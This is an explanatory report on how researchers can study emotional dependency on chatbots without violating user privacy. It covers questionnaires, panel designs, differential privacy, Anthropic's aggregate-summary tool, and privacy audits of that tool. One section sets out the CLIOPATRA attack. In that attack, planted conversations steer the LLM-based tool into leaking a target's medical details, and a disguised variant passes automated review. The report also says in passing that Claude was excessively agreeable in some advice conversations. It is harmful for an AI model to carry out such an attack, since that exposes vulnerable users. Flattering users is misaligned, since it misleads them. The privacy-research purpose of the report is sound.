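# Studying emotional dependency on chatbots without violating user privacy

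## Emotional dependency and why its study needs individual histories

Emotional dependency on a chatbot is reliance on it for emotional support that the person finds hard to reduce, or that crowds out other parts of life. Some questionnaires call it emotional dependence. The chatbot may be a companion app such as Replika, which offers a persona to befriend or date, or a general assistant such as ChatGPT that someone confides in. Personal use of both kinds is common. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites polling that found 27 percent of Americans use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. That figure doesn't separate people who ask for dating advice once from people who would struggle to stop.

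Telling those groups apart is hard because dependency builds over weeks or months. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, points out that harm from repeated interaction may not occur within any single conversation. To see dependency develop, researchers have to link one person's conversations or survey answers over time. But these linked records are among the most sensitive data a chatbot company can hold, and many privacy protections work by breaking the links.

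### Heavy use, attachment, loneliness and problematic use

Time spent is easy to count but is a poor measure of dependency. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in how someone manages distress. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who spent longer each day ended with higher dependence scores, but one standard deviation more daily time was associated with a score only about a tenth of a point higher on a scale from one to five.

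Searching for emotional conversations could miss some cases of dependency. In that trial, among people who talked for longer each day, those assigned impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, showed more dependence than those who chose their own topics. Fang and colleagues suggest that some of these users may have come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving, which would be a different condition from emotional dependency.

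In psychology, attachment means something stricter than fondness. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, lists four signs of it: a person wants to stay close to the figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School told Boles that "attachment to an AI is not problematic per se" and that it can make people more resilient. An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, proposes looking at inflexibility instead. Its untested hypothesis is that trouble adapting when one particular AI relationship changes predicts lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does.

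Loneliness is a feeling about one's human relationships, and it may come before chatbot use, after it, or both. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links in both directions. Problematic use resembles addiction, in that people lose control over the habit, let it displace other priorities, or continue despite conflict and harm. It overlaps with emotional dependency, but someone who cannot write an email without ChatGPT may have problematic use with little emotional involvement.

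### What the questionnaires ask

Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes, each with its own questionnaire. They used the Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS), the eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) and the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6).

| Questionnaire | Outcome | What people rate | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-9, "craving" part only | Emotional dependence | Distress when separated from the chatbot; the sense of needing it | 1–5 |
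| PCUS | Problematic use | Preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control, use to change one's mood | 1–5 |
| ULS-8 | Loneliness | Statements such as "I lack companionship" | 1–4 |
| LSNS-6 | Social contact | For example, how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month | 0–5 |

The ADS-9 began as a scale for relationships between people. In *Concept of Affective Dependence and Validation of an Affective Dependence Scale*, Sirvent-Ruiz, Moral-Jiménez and colleagues (2022) assume that some interdependence is normal and becomes pathological only if it causes excessive suffering. Their scale has two parts, Submission (adapting and subjugating oneself to the other person) and Craving (an imperative need for the other person, with disturbed states of mind). The ChatGPT trial used only the Craving part, with a chatbot in place of the other person.

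So the trial's "dependence" score measures craving. Evidence that the chatbot has pushed anything aside would have to come from the PCUS, which covers impairment in daily life, or from the LSNS-6. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening instead of seeing friends, and feels fine about it, could score low on craving and still fit the definition of dependency. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents by other researchers, made the same adaptation. It took the craving part of an interpersonal scale, replaced romantic partners with AI, and had five experts rate the new items. The experts largely agreed that the items were relevant, but their agreement does not establish that a high score predicts harm.

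The PCUS has had more conventional testing. In *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (2026), 301 adults completed its 11 items, and answers to different items correlated strongly enough for a single total to summarize them. However, two people can reach the same total through different symptoms.

### The dispute over the concept

Psychologists disagree about whether any of this amounts to a disorder. In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints. They asked what researchers had measured before applying words like "addiction" to it. According to Dolan, they concluded that people do form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not establish true attachment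 or a distinct behavioral addiction. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90 percent reported loneliness and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the app. Such results are consistent with either a comforting habit or a harmful one.

The review is narrative and covers a set of studies that its authors describe as non-exhaustive. The logs of their original database search were lost, so they had to verify each source afterwards. The review is good evidence that the 12 studies do not prove addiction, but much weaker evidence that chatbot addiction does not exist.

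Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes contrary findings. Matt Namvarpour and colleagues analyzed 318 posts and found all six components that psychologists associate with behavioral addiction, including withdrawal, escalating use and conflict between wanting to continue and feeling bad about it. Many of the teenagers described chatbot use that began as helpful or harmless but that they later struggled to stop. But people who post about a problem are a selected group, and finding all six components across 318 posts doesn't show that any one teenager had all six. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* also places chatbot reliance in an addiction framework, though it describes the evidence on psychiatric outcomes as limited. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews symptoms,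 risk factors and questionnaires without treating the condition as an established diagnosis.

Some of the disagreement comes from imprecise measurement. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* covers eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence. Three measured it as a form of attachment, while five used addiction frameworks even though they were examining attachment-like bonds. According to the scoping review on mental health harms, symptom scales may mix emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool, and scales of emotional closeness may not include any indicator of dependence.

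Researchers can study dependency without settling the diagnosis. "Hard to reduce" implies that someone tried to cut back and failed. "Crowds out" implies that the chatbot now takes time that once went to friends, sleep or work. Both phrases describe a change in one person. A single survey can ask people to recall such a change, but memory is unreliable for gradual changes.

### Panels and repeated cross-sections

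A panel study measures the same people repeatedly. A repeated cross-section measures a new sample of people or conversations each time, so it cannot follow individuals over time.

Suppose two platforms have a million users each, and every month an automated classifier on each platform flags 2 percent of them for possible dependency. On platform A, the same 20,000 people are flagged every month from January to December. On platform B, the classifier flags 20,000 people each month whom it has never flagged before, so by the end of December it has flagged 240,000, or 24 percent of all users. A fresh sample of users each month would show 2 percent on both platforms all year, however large the sample.

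The two situations call for different responses. Platform A has a small group of people who seem to be stuck. On platform B, a great many people may be going through a bad month, or the classifier may be wrong. A classifier that flagged 2 percent of users at random every month would flag about 21.5 percent of them at least once in a year, close to platform B's figure. Real platforms probably lie somewhere between. If half of each month's flagged users were never flagged again and new people replaced them, the yearly share would be 13 percent, and the monthly totals would again look the same.

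Following people for just two months is enough to distinguish the extremes, since all of January's flagged users on platform A are flagged again in February and none are on platform B. Detecting gradual worsening takes longer and requires knowing each person's starting point. In the ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues found that the average dependence score after the first week was only 1.45 out of 5, and that people's scores at that point strongly predicted their final scores. A person who finishes at 3 has become more dependent if they began at 1, but not if they began at 3.

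A study of grief over chatbot updates shows the same problem in real data. De Freitas's team analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from communities devoted to Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before a major update with the 30 days after. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent in the Replika community and from 20 to 33 percent in the ChatGPT community. Because these are percentages of posts, they are not enough on their own to tell whether the mood of regular posters worsened or whether unhappy users began posting because of the update.

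Panels are subject to attrition, in which people leave the study, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. A panel also needs something that connects each person's record this month to last month's.

### Pseudonymous, anonymous and aggregated data

The identifier that links a user's records is usually an account number or a random code. Records that carry such an identifier but no names are pseudonymous. Phang and colleagues used pseudonymous data. Software labeled each conversation without anyone reading the text, and the labels stayed tied to internal user identifiers so that the researchers could study change over time.

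Anonymous data meets a far higher standard, because no one can reasonably use it to single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them. Deleting names is not enough to meet that standard, because a spouse or employer may still recognize an account's owner from a year of its activity, for example from a gap in August and a week of overnight use in November.

Aggregated data consists of totals and averages over groups. It often has an aggregation threshold, the minimum number of users or conversations a group must contain before anyone can see its figures. Aggregates can also reveal information about individuals. If a company publishes that 212 users in a group are flagged, and then publishes 211 for the same group minus one person, subtraction reveals that the person was flagged. A threshold of 100 users would not prevent this, because both groups are larger than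 that.

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this kind of inference. It requires the publisher to add random noise, so that a published result would be almost equally likely with or without one unit of data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one unit, let M be the noisy procedure that produces the result, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure satisfies differential privacy with privacy budget ε if, whichever of the two datasets one calls D,

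Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone's record is in the data, the published result can raise that belief to at most 52.5 percent at ε = 0.1, 73 percent at ε = 1, and just over 99 percent at ε = 5. For a simple count of people, the standard method adds noise that averages about 1/ε. At ε = 1, the count would be off by roughly one person in platform A's 20,000, although every further release uses up more of the privacy budget.

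The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one unit. D and D′ differ by a single conversation under conversation-level protection, and by everything one person contributed under user-level protection. For someone with 300 conversations in the data, a conversation-level guarantee of ε = 0.1 becomes only ε = 30 for the whole record, and e^30 is about ten trillion, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. The heaviest users therefore get the weakest protection, though they are the people most relevant to a study of dependency. User-level protection covers them properly, but when the published figure is a count of conversations, it requires either 300 times as much noise or a cap on how many conversations each person may contribute, which discards most of the heaviest users' data.

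Counting people avoids much of this. Suppose an analyst publishes only the number of users flagged in at least six of the past twelve months, and the true count is 20,000 on platform A and zero on platform B. Each person can change the count by at most one, so the analyst could release it with user-level protection at ε = 1 and still easily tell the platforms apart. But a person or machine must first hold twelve months of flags for every account, where a hacker, a court or a curious employee might obtain them. If the company had deleted its identifiers at the end of each month, no analyst could have produced the count at any level of noise. So for every method of studying dependency, the central question is which protections prevent anyone from computing a history, and which only prevent people from seeing or publishing it.

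## Aggregate summaries of conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studies its users with a tool that shows researchers descriptions of groups of conversations but never the conversations themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) introduced the tool under that name, and Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The company has used it to count emotional conversations and to rate how attached or reliant users sound in them. Such counts can give a rough idea of how common something is, but they are poor evidence of whether any one person is getting worse.

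### How the tool works

To begin an analysis, a researcher writes a question, such as "What is the overall topic of the conversation?" Claude reads each conversation in a random sample and answers in a sentence or two, under instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. If someone describes dreading work since a divorce, the answer might be "The user sought comfort about job stress after a separation." Other questions have a fixed list of answers, and ordinary code handles the simplest questions, such as how many messages a conversation contains.

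Software then converts each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means groups nearby answers, and the tool deletes any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about an attack on the tool, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. Claude reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private details. Finally, Claude grades the descriptions for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the tool removes groups whose descriptions contain private information. The software tallies answers from a fixed list without grouping them.

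The method costs only about $49 for 100,000 conversations, but it doesn't mathematically guarantee privacy. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy difficult to apply to rich written descriptions, so they used several imperfect layers of protection and tested whether private details got through.

In an accuracy test, the tool assigned 94 percent of 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. But identifying a topic is easier than judging a feeling, and Anthropic cautions in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that the original tests did not cover questions about users' emotional states. It also warns that two runs on the same data will produce different groups, and that the tool's instructions favor descriptions that name harmful behavior clearly, so a group's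 title can sound worse than the typical conversation in it. The company recommends questions with fixed answers for measuring how common something is, and treats the written descriptions as illustrations.

### Emotional conversations in 2025

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) drew on about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid personal accounts over 13 days in April 2025. The researchers removed writing tasks, such as drafting stories or blog posts, and then kept the conversations that Claude classified as affective, in which people sought things like relationship advice, coaching, counseling, companionship or romantic roleplay. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9 percent of the total. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than half a percent of the total.

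Three people checked the classification by labeling 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude's labels for the type of conversation matched theirs 84.3 percent of the time, according to the study's appendix. The 2.9 percent figure is therefore approximate, though OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also found that emotional use of ChatGPT was uncommon.

A low share of emotional conversations doesn't imply a low rate of dependency. One heavily dependent person among thousands of programmers barely changes the percentage. The filter may also discard relevant cases, like the heavy users in Fang and colleagues' trial who showed dependence even though they were assigned impersonal topics.

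The study's most encouraging result is that people, on average, ended conversations slightly more positive than they began. Claude rated the tone of the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, in conversations with at least six user messages. The most common result was no change, and the researchers found no separate cluster of conversations that spiraled downward.

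However, the ratings measure tone, not content. Claude's instructions are to rate a peaceful remark about death as positive, so a user who cheerfully reports no longer needing friends would presumably be rated positive too. Anthropic also notes that people may open with a problem and then discuss it in calmer language, which would look like an improvement in mood even if they felt no better. Even a real improvement isn't evidence against dependency, because someone who feels better after every conversation has a good reason to come back. The harm, if there is any, would show up in how often they return and what they stop doing.

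The sample held an average of at most 1.15 conversations per user in each affective category. Anthropic reasonably cites this figure to show that a few heavy users did not drive the results. It also means that the researchers rarely had a second conversation from the same person, so the sample contained almost no information about whether users returned. They acknowledge that emotional dependency was difficult to study because they had no longitudinal data and did not analyze individual users.

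### Ratings of attachment and reliance

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring dependency. They mainly studied "disempowerment potential", the chance that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. But they also rated conversations for attachment and reliance, each on a four-level scale from none to severe. One of their examples of severe attachment is "I don't know who I am without you". Severe reliance means the person cannot function without the AI.

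The sample was 1.5 million conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest. Anthropic reports severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500. Those rates correspond to roughly 1,250 and 600 conversations in the sample. Mild forms of each appeared in about 1 in 150.

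Over 95 percent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard with only four levels, since a rating of "severe" passes where a person would have chosen "moderate". Small errors can also distort the counts for rare categories. If the model wrongly rated just 1 conversation in 5,000 as severe reliance, half of the reported severe cases would be mistakes.

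The written descriptions show the behavior behind the ratings. Some users consulted Claude before almost every action and kept returning after saying they meant to decide things for themselves. Others kept "memory files" to preserve their AI partner's identity between sessions. These cases fit the definition of dependency well because the users described their own histories. A person who opens a new conversation every night with "rough day again" and never mentions the other nights would give the model much less evidence of dependency.

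About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people whose human support was absent, estranged or explicitly rejected. A single conversation seldom shows whether the isolation came before or after the reliance on Claude. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they found that some users sound dependent but could not observe the dependency developing. A headline in The Decoder, a technology news site, nonetheless referred to how users "develop" emotional dependency on Claude.

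### A rising trend with no settled cause

Sharma and colleagues also examined whether these patterns were becoming more common. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers used conversations that users had rated, which the company stores for longer. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Claude.ai shares the full conversation with Anthropic. The researchers classified more than 500,000 of these conversations, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The combined share showing any of four risk factors, which include attachment and reliance, also rose. Both shares stayed below 10 percent.

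People brought more personal topics to Claude, which may explain part of the increase, but the rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics cannot explain all of it. The increase also roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it continued over several months, and a new model alone would more plausibly cause a sudden jump.

The remaining possible explanations are that users became more vulnerable, that they became more willing to talk about it, or that different users started rating conversations. Suppose that in one month users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 600 are complaints about failures such as broken code and 50 show signs of disempowerment. A better model then halves the complaints, so users rate only 700 conversations. If 50 still show signs of disempowerment, the share rises from 5 percent to 7.1 percent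 even though nobody relates to Claude differently. The researchers' check on topics does not rule out such a shift, because it can also happen within a topic.

The researchers concluded that several of these causes were probably at work and that they could not separate them. Following the same raters through the year would have helped, because if their conversations had also changed, a change in who gives feedback could not be the full explanation. But Anthropic describes this feedback as anonymous, and the researchers analyzed every conversation as a separate case.

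### The pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR

All of these figures are open to the objection that Anthropic chose the questions, supplied the data, labeled it with its own model and decided what to publish about its own product. *Who's in Charge?* was accepted at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but that does not mean that anyone outside the company has checked the underlying conversations. Anthropic accepts part of the objection, acknowledging that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions.

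In 2026 Anthropic tried a different arrangement, in which three outside groups each designed their own study: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai, and METR received results from about 250,000 on Claude Code, a programming tool. All the conversations took place in April and May of that year.

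No outside researcher saw a raw conversation. The researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them on its own servers, and its staff read the description of every group of conversations before sharing it with the researchers. The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy; otherwise, the researchers could publish whatever they found. Anthropic edited or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the conversation groups in each study, not counting one Oxford question for which it withheld all results.

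The company withheld those results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions. Phrasing questions well proved to be a general difficulty. Anthropic's researchers refine their questions over weeks, but repeated privacy reviews made that impractical for outside researchers. The outside researchers practiced on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare each answer with the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories when applied to real Claude conversations.

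Anthropic's guidance says that if a question asks what is wrong in each conversation and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find something wrong in all of them. If asked "How does this user rely on the assistant emotionally?", Claude could treat a request for a soup recipe as evidence of reliance. Someone reading the conversation would spot the mistake immediately, but the privacy rules prevent anyone from reading it.

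None of the three groups set out to measure dependency. Stanford studied how people divide work with Claude, and METR studied how much time Claude Code saves. The Oxford group came closest to studying dependency. Its early results show that warmth from Claude tended to occur in the same conversations as positive feeling from users, and refusals or disagreement from Claude in the same conversations as pushback. These are associations within conversations, and they rely on the kind of emotional question that the tool's original tests did not cover. They do not show whether warmth brings people back more often than is good for them.

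The pilot resolves the objection about who asks the questions and partly resolves the one about publication, since Anthropic also released the aggregate results for anyone to analyze. It does much less to allow verification. Anthropic picked groups it already had relationships with, drew the samples, and kept the final say over which results to share. Claude did the labeling, and partners could not check its labels against the conversations.

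METR partly worked around this problem by comparing Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated. A study of dependency could similarly compare Claude's ratings of conversations with questionnaire answers from the users who took part.

### Why the design cannot follow a person

Each study in the pilot drew its own random sample from its own period, which Anthropic counts as a privacy protection. In its threat model, a written assessment of how someone might use the published results to identify users, Anthropic judges that combining several studies would be an ineffective attack because the samples differ. It says it would revisit this judgment if it ever ran several studies on one sample or supported longitudinal research. A study that followed people over time would therefore need a new privacy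 assessment as well as new software.

Larger samples would not help much in showing how people change. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a month and a study samples 250,000 of them, or 1 in 400. A person with 30 conversations that month has about a 7 percent chance of appearing in the sample. The chance of appearing in two such studies is about 0.5 percent, and in three about 0.04 percent. Even then, the results would not show that it was the same person. To track change, researchers would have to sample accounts rather than conversations.

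Researchers may have good reasons to discard repeat conversations from the same user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. The filter kept heavy users from dominating results such as the finding that Claude was excessively agreeable in 25 percent of conversations seeking relationship advice, compared with 9 percent of guidance conversations overall. But it also removed the roughly 361,000 conversations that could have shown what the same people said at another time.

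The software can filter for unique users and require a minimum number of accounts per group only because it can tell which conversations share an account. Anthropic also runs a separate version of the tool to enforce its usage rules. That version omits the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a small number of authorized staff can trace its results back to individual accounts. So the research version keeps researchers from seeing users' histories, but the company could still compute them. Deleting old conversations gives stronger protection because the company can no longer compute histories from them.

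Anthropic took a step toward data on individuals in its June 2026 Economic Index report, part of a series on how people use Claude for work. It linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of up to 20 sessions per person, covering a few weeks from mid-May to early June. The report examined attitudes to work, and a few weeks is short for studying a habit that may take months to form. It also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which in a study of dependency would leave out people who had cut back. Still, it shows that Anthropic can connect one person's sessions and publish only group results. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT users went further by linking conversations to accounts over time.

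### Comparing new and long-standing users

Comparing accounts of different ages is easier than following people over time. If dependency grows with use, conversations from year-old accounts should show more of it than conversations from new ones, and a researcher could check this in a single week's sample. The only extra information needed for each conversation would be the date its account was created.

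*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March Economic Index report, made this kind of comparison using a week of conversations from February. Claude judged conversations from accounts at least six months old to be successful about 5 percentage points more often than those from newer accounts. The gap was still 3 to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for the task and other differences. Personal use made up 38 percent of conversations for people who had signed up a year earlier and 44 percent for the newest users.

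The data don't establish that people move away from personal use as they gain experience, because early users of a new technology are often programmers and other professionals, who may have used Claude mainly for work from the first day. The report also acknowledges survivorship bias. Its sample could include only people who were still using Claude, so it missed anyone who had signed up a year earlier and then left.

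This second problem is severe for dependency, because dependency itself probably affects who stays. The table shows two hypothetical cases for 10,000 people who sign up in the same month, with each person counted once. In the first, nobody's dependency changes, but dependent users are much more likely to keep their accounts. In the second, 800 people become dependent during the year, and most dependent users then quit, perhaps because they are dissatisfied or because quitting is how they recover.

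| | Nobody changes | Many become dependent, then quit |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent at sign-up | 500 (5%) | 200 (2%) |
| Become dependent during the year | 0 | 800 |
| Dependent users still active after a year | 450 | 150 |
| Other users still active after a year | 2,850 | 7,500 |
| Dependent share of active users after a year | 13.6% | 2.0% |

Suppose also that this year's new users resemble last year's. In the first case, the comparison would show that 5 percent of new users and 13.6 percent of long-standing users are dependent, and the chatbot would appear to be causing serious harm. In the second case, it would show that 2 percent of each group is dependent, and the chatbot would appear harmless even though 8 percent of the people who signed up had become dependent on it.

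Publishing how many people leave would show the size of the problem without exposing anyone. In the first case, readers would learn that only 3,300 of the original 10,000 remained. Without any information about the other 6,700, they could conclude only that between 4.5 and 71.5 percent of sign-ups were dependent at the end of the year or when they left. To narrow that range, the company would have to check whether people who left had shown signs of dependency beforehand. This requires much less data than a full record of anyone's conversations, but the company would still have to keep an early flag for each account and check months later whether the person is still there.

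## Tests of the privacy of aggregate summaries

Aggregate summaries omit the individual histories that a study of dependency needs, but they give users some protection from anyone who reads the published results. Researchers have tested that protection in two systems. A two-week attempt to identify users from the results of Anthropic's tool failed, but a laboratory copy of the tool leaked medical details when attackers could add their own conversations. Google's URANIA, which has a mathematical privacy guarantee, resisted the same attack better. However, its guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it is weakest for the people who talk to a chatbot most.

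### Anthropic's threat model

Anthropic wants the results it shares to be anonymous, meaning that nobody can use them to isolate a person, link records about that person or infer anything specific about them. It takes these three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board.

The imagined attacker is a "motivated intruder", the UK data protection regulator's term for a competent outsider who wants to identify someone and will use any public source to do it. Anthropic also assumes that the attacker has the most capable AI models and knows exactly how the tool works.

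Anthropic counts it as a harm if an attacker links a named person to something they discussed with Claude, or learns a sensitive fact about an identifiable person. It also counts exposing a small, recognizable group, such as one religious congregation, or an organization's confidential plans. Narrowing a group to twenty real people can be harmful too, and Anthropic considers this much worse for people seeking advice on ending a relationship than for swimmers. By that standard, a group whose members say they cannot sleep without talking to an AI partner would need strong protection.

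Readers can sometimes infer the size of a category that the tool hid for being too small. If the tool reports that 70 percent of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 percent show medium, readers can work out that one shows high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if the number helps to expose someone. Studies of dependency would often allow such inferences, because severe cases are rare.

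The threat model covers only the results that Anthropic shares with outside researchers. It leaves out the company's own handling of conversations and the security of its servers.

### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic gave the results of its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR to privacy specialists at Imperial College London before publishing them. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, to try to identify users or violate the threat model in some other way. They identified no one and found no violation.

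In testing, one group of conversations was linked to a popular open-source software project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Many unrelated people use that project, so the link exposed nobody. Anthropic still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording.

The audit is good evidence that a capable outsider would struggle to identify anyone from those results. But the specialists received finished results, so they could not test what happens when an attacker tampers with the data beforehand. The pilot studies also covered work, coding and users' feelings in general, and a relative or former partner might more easily recognize descriptions of someone's most intimate attachments.

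### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* is a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026 by researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google. It examines an attacker who interferes by adding conversations to the data before the analysis starts, hoping that the tool will group them with one person's conversation and then reveal that person's private details in the group's description.

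The researchers built a local copy of Anthropic's system and attacked that instead of the live one. They ran the copy on 1,000 public conversations from WildChat plus one artificial medical conversation, which was the target, and repeated this for 100 targets. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to identify the disease from a list of possibilities.

In the most successful setup, which ran a copy of the tool on Qwen models, the attacker extracted a disease for 65 percent of targets and was right 98 percent of the time. A strong language model that saw only the known facts guessed correctly for 22 percent of targets. When the tool ran on Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote its instructions, the attacker extracted a disease for only 17 percent of targets, although every answer was correct.

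The attack also succeeded less often as the number of conversations grew. In another test on Claude models, in which the attacker knew five symptoms, the success rate was 26 percent with 1,000 conversations, 8 percent with 10,000 and 2 percent with 100,000. Each study in Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000 conversations.

Some of the tool's safeguards performed poorly. Claude's summaries of single conversations, which are supposed to omit identifying details, still revealed the patient's gender for 53 percent of targets and the disease for 49 percent. Neither fact alone identifies anyone, but combined with an age and a symptom they might.

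The researchers ran the final privacy check on 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and it rated none of them unacceptable. More than half received the top grade, partly because they contained no names or places. But a description without a name could still identify someone, such as a recently widowed nurse who talks to an AI version of her husband every night.

### Whether the attack is practical

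Anthropic thinks attackers could plant conversations, but that doing so would be far too difficult for what they would gain. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so attackers would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. Their conversations would then have to be selected in random sampling, be similar enough to be grouped together, and pass automated and human review.

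The failed privacy check casts doubt on automated review. Human review may not be much safer, because a version of the attack disguised to make the descriptions look harmless worked on Claude models about as often as the undisguised version.

Sampling is a stronger defense. If a study samples 1 in 400 conversations, an attacker would have to submit about 20,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, spread over enough accounts to meet the tool's minimum. A target with one relevant conversation would have a 0.25 percent chance of appearing in the sample, compared with about 7 percent for someone with 30, so heavy users are easier targets.

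The researchers reply that giving outsiders access makes the attack easier. A partner in a study, or an acquaintance of one, might know the study's question and dates in advance. Anthropic's threat model covers outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who abuse a study's design, but not a researcher who helps someone plant conversations. This gap could matter because the pilot's partnerships began in February 2026 and its samples came from April and May. The researchers also cite an Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already submit enormous numbers of conversations.

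In *Research highlight*, privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines takes a position between the two. Desfontaines criticizes Anthropic for presenting the tool as inherently private without a rigorous analysis, but adds that it may not need differential privacy in practice. This is because Anthropic samples conversations, probably has reasonable internal security and does not share the data publicly. The last reason no longer holds, since Anthropic publicly released the pilot's aggregate results with *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) and hopes to expand the program.

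A published study seems to pose little danger to most users. The danger is greater for someone who has many similar conversations and whose former partner or relative already knows a lot about them, which could describe many dependent users. Anthropic's plan to raise the minimum group size would make an attack harder, but accounts planted by an attacker would still count toward the minimum.

### How URANIA works

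Tamkin and colleagues had considered differential privacy hard to apply to rich written descriptions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, found a way around this by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the descriptions. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation in one sentence, and software converts the sentence into an embedding.
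2. A private version of k-means chooses the centers of the groups, with random noise added so that no single conversation has much influence on them. Each conversation then joins the group with the nearest center. The system never publishes which conversation went where.
3. The system counts the conversations in each group, adds noise to the counts, and drops any group whose noisy count is too small.
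4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise again and keeps the most common ones.
5. A language model writes a title and description for the group from those keywords alone.

The privacy budgets of the separate steps add up to a total ε. The last step uses none of the budget, because the model sees only keywords that the noise already protects. So the guarantee holds even if the model fails to follow its instructions or someone manipulates it, whereas Anthropic's tool depends on its models following instructions.

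The fixed list also limits what anyone can learn from the results. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. A version of the system without privacy protection titled the group "Russian Language Support and Communication". URANIA's title was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the list. Researchers studying dependency could add phrases such as "failed to cut back" to the list in advance, but they would miss any sign of dependency they had not thought of.

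### Privacy gained and detail lost

Liu and colleagues compared URANIA with the unprotected version on a public collection of conversations. Without noise, URANIA captured 91 percent of the topics that the unprotected version found. At a total privacy budget of about 17, it captured 72 percent. At a budget of about 5, which is still a weak guarantee, it captured 8 percent, and the number of groups fell from roughly 3,700 to 300.

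An AI judge nevertheless chose URANIA's descriptions over the unprotected ones 62 to 70 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a judge scored them separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would penalize the loss of detail more than the judge did.

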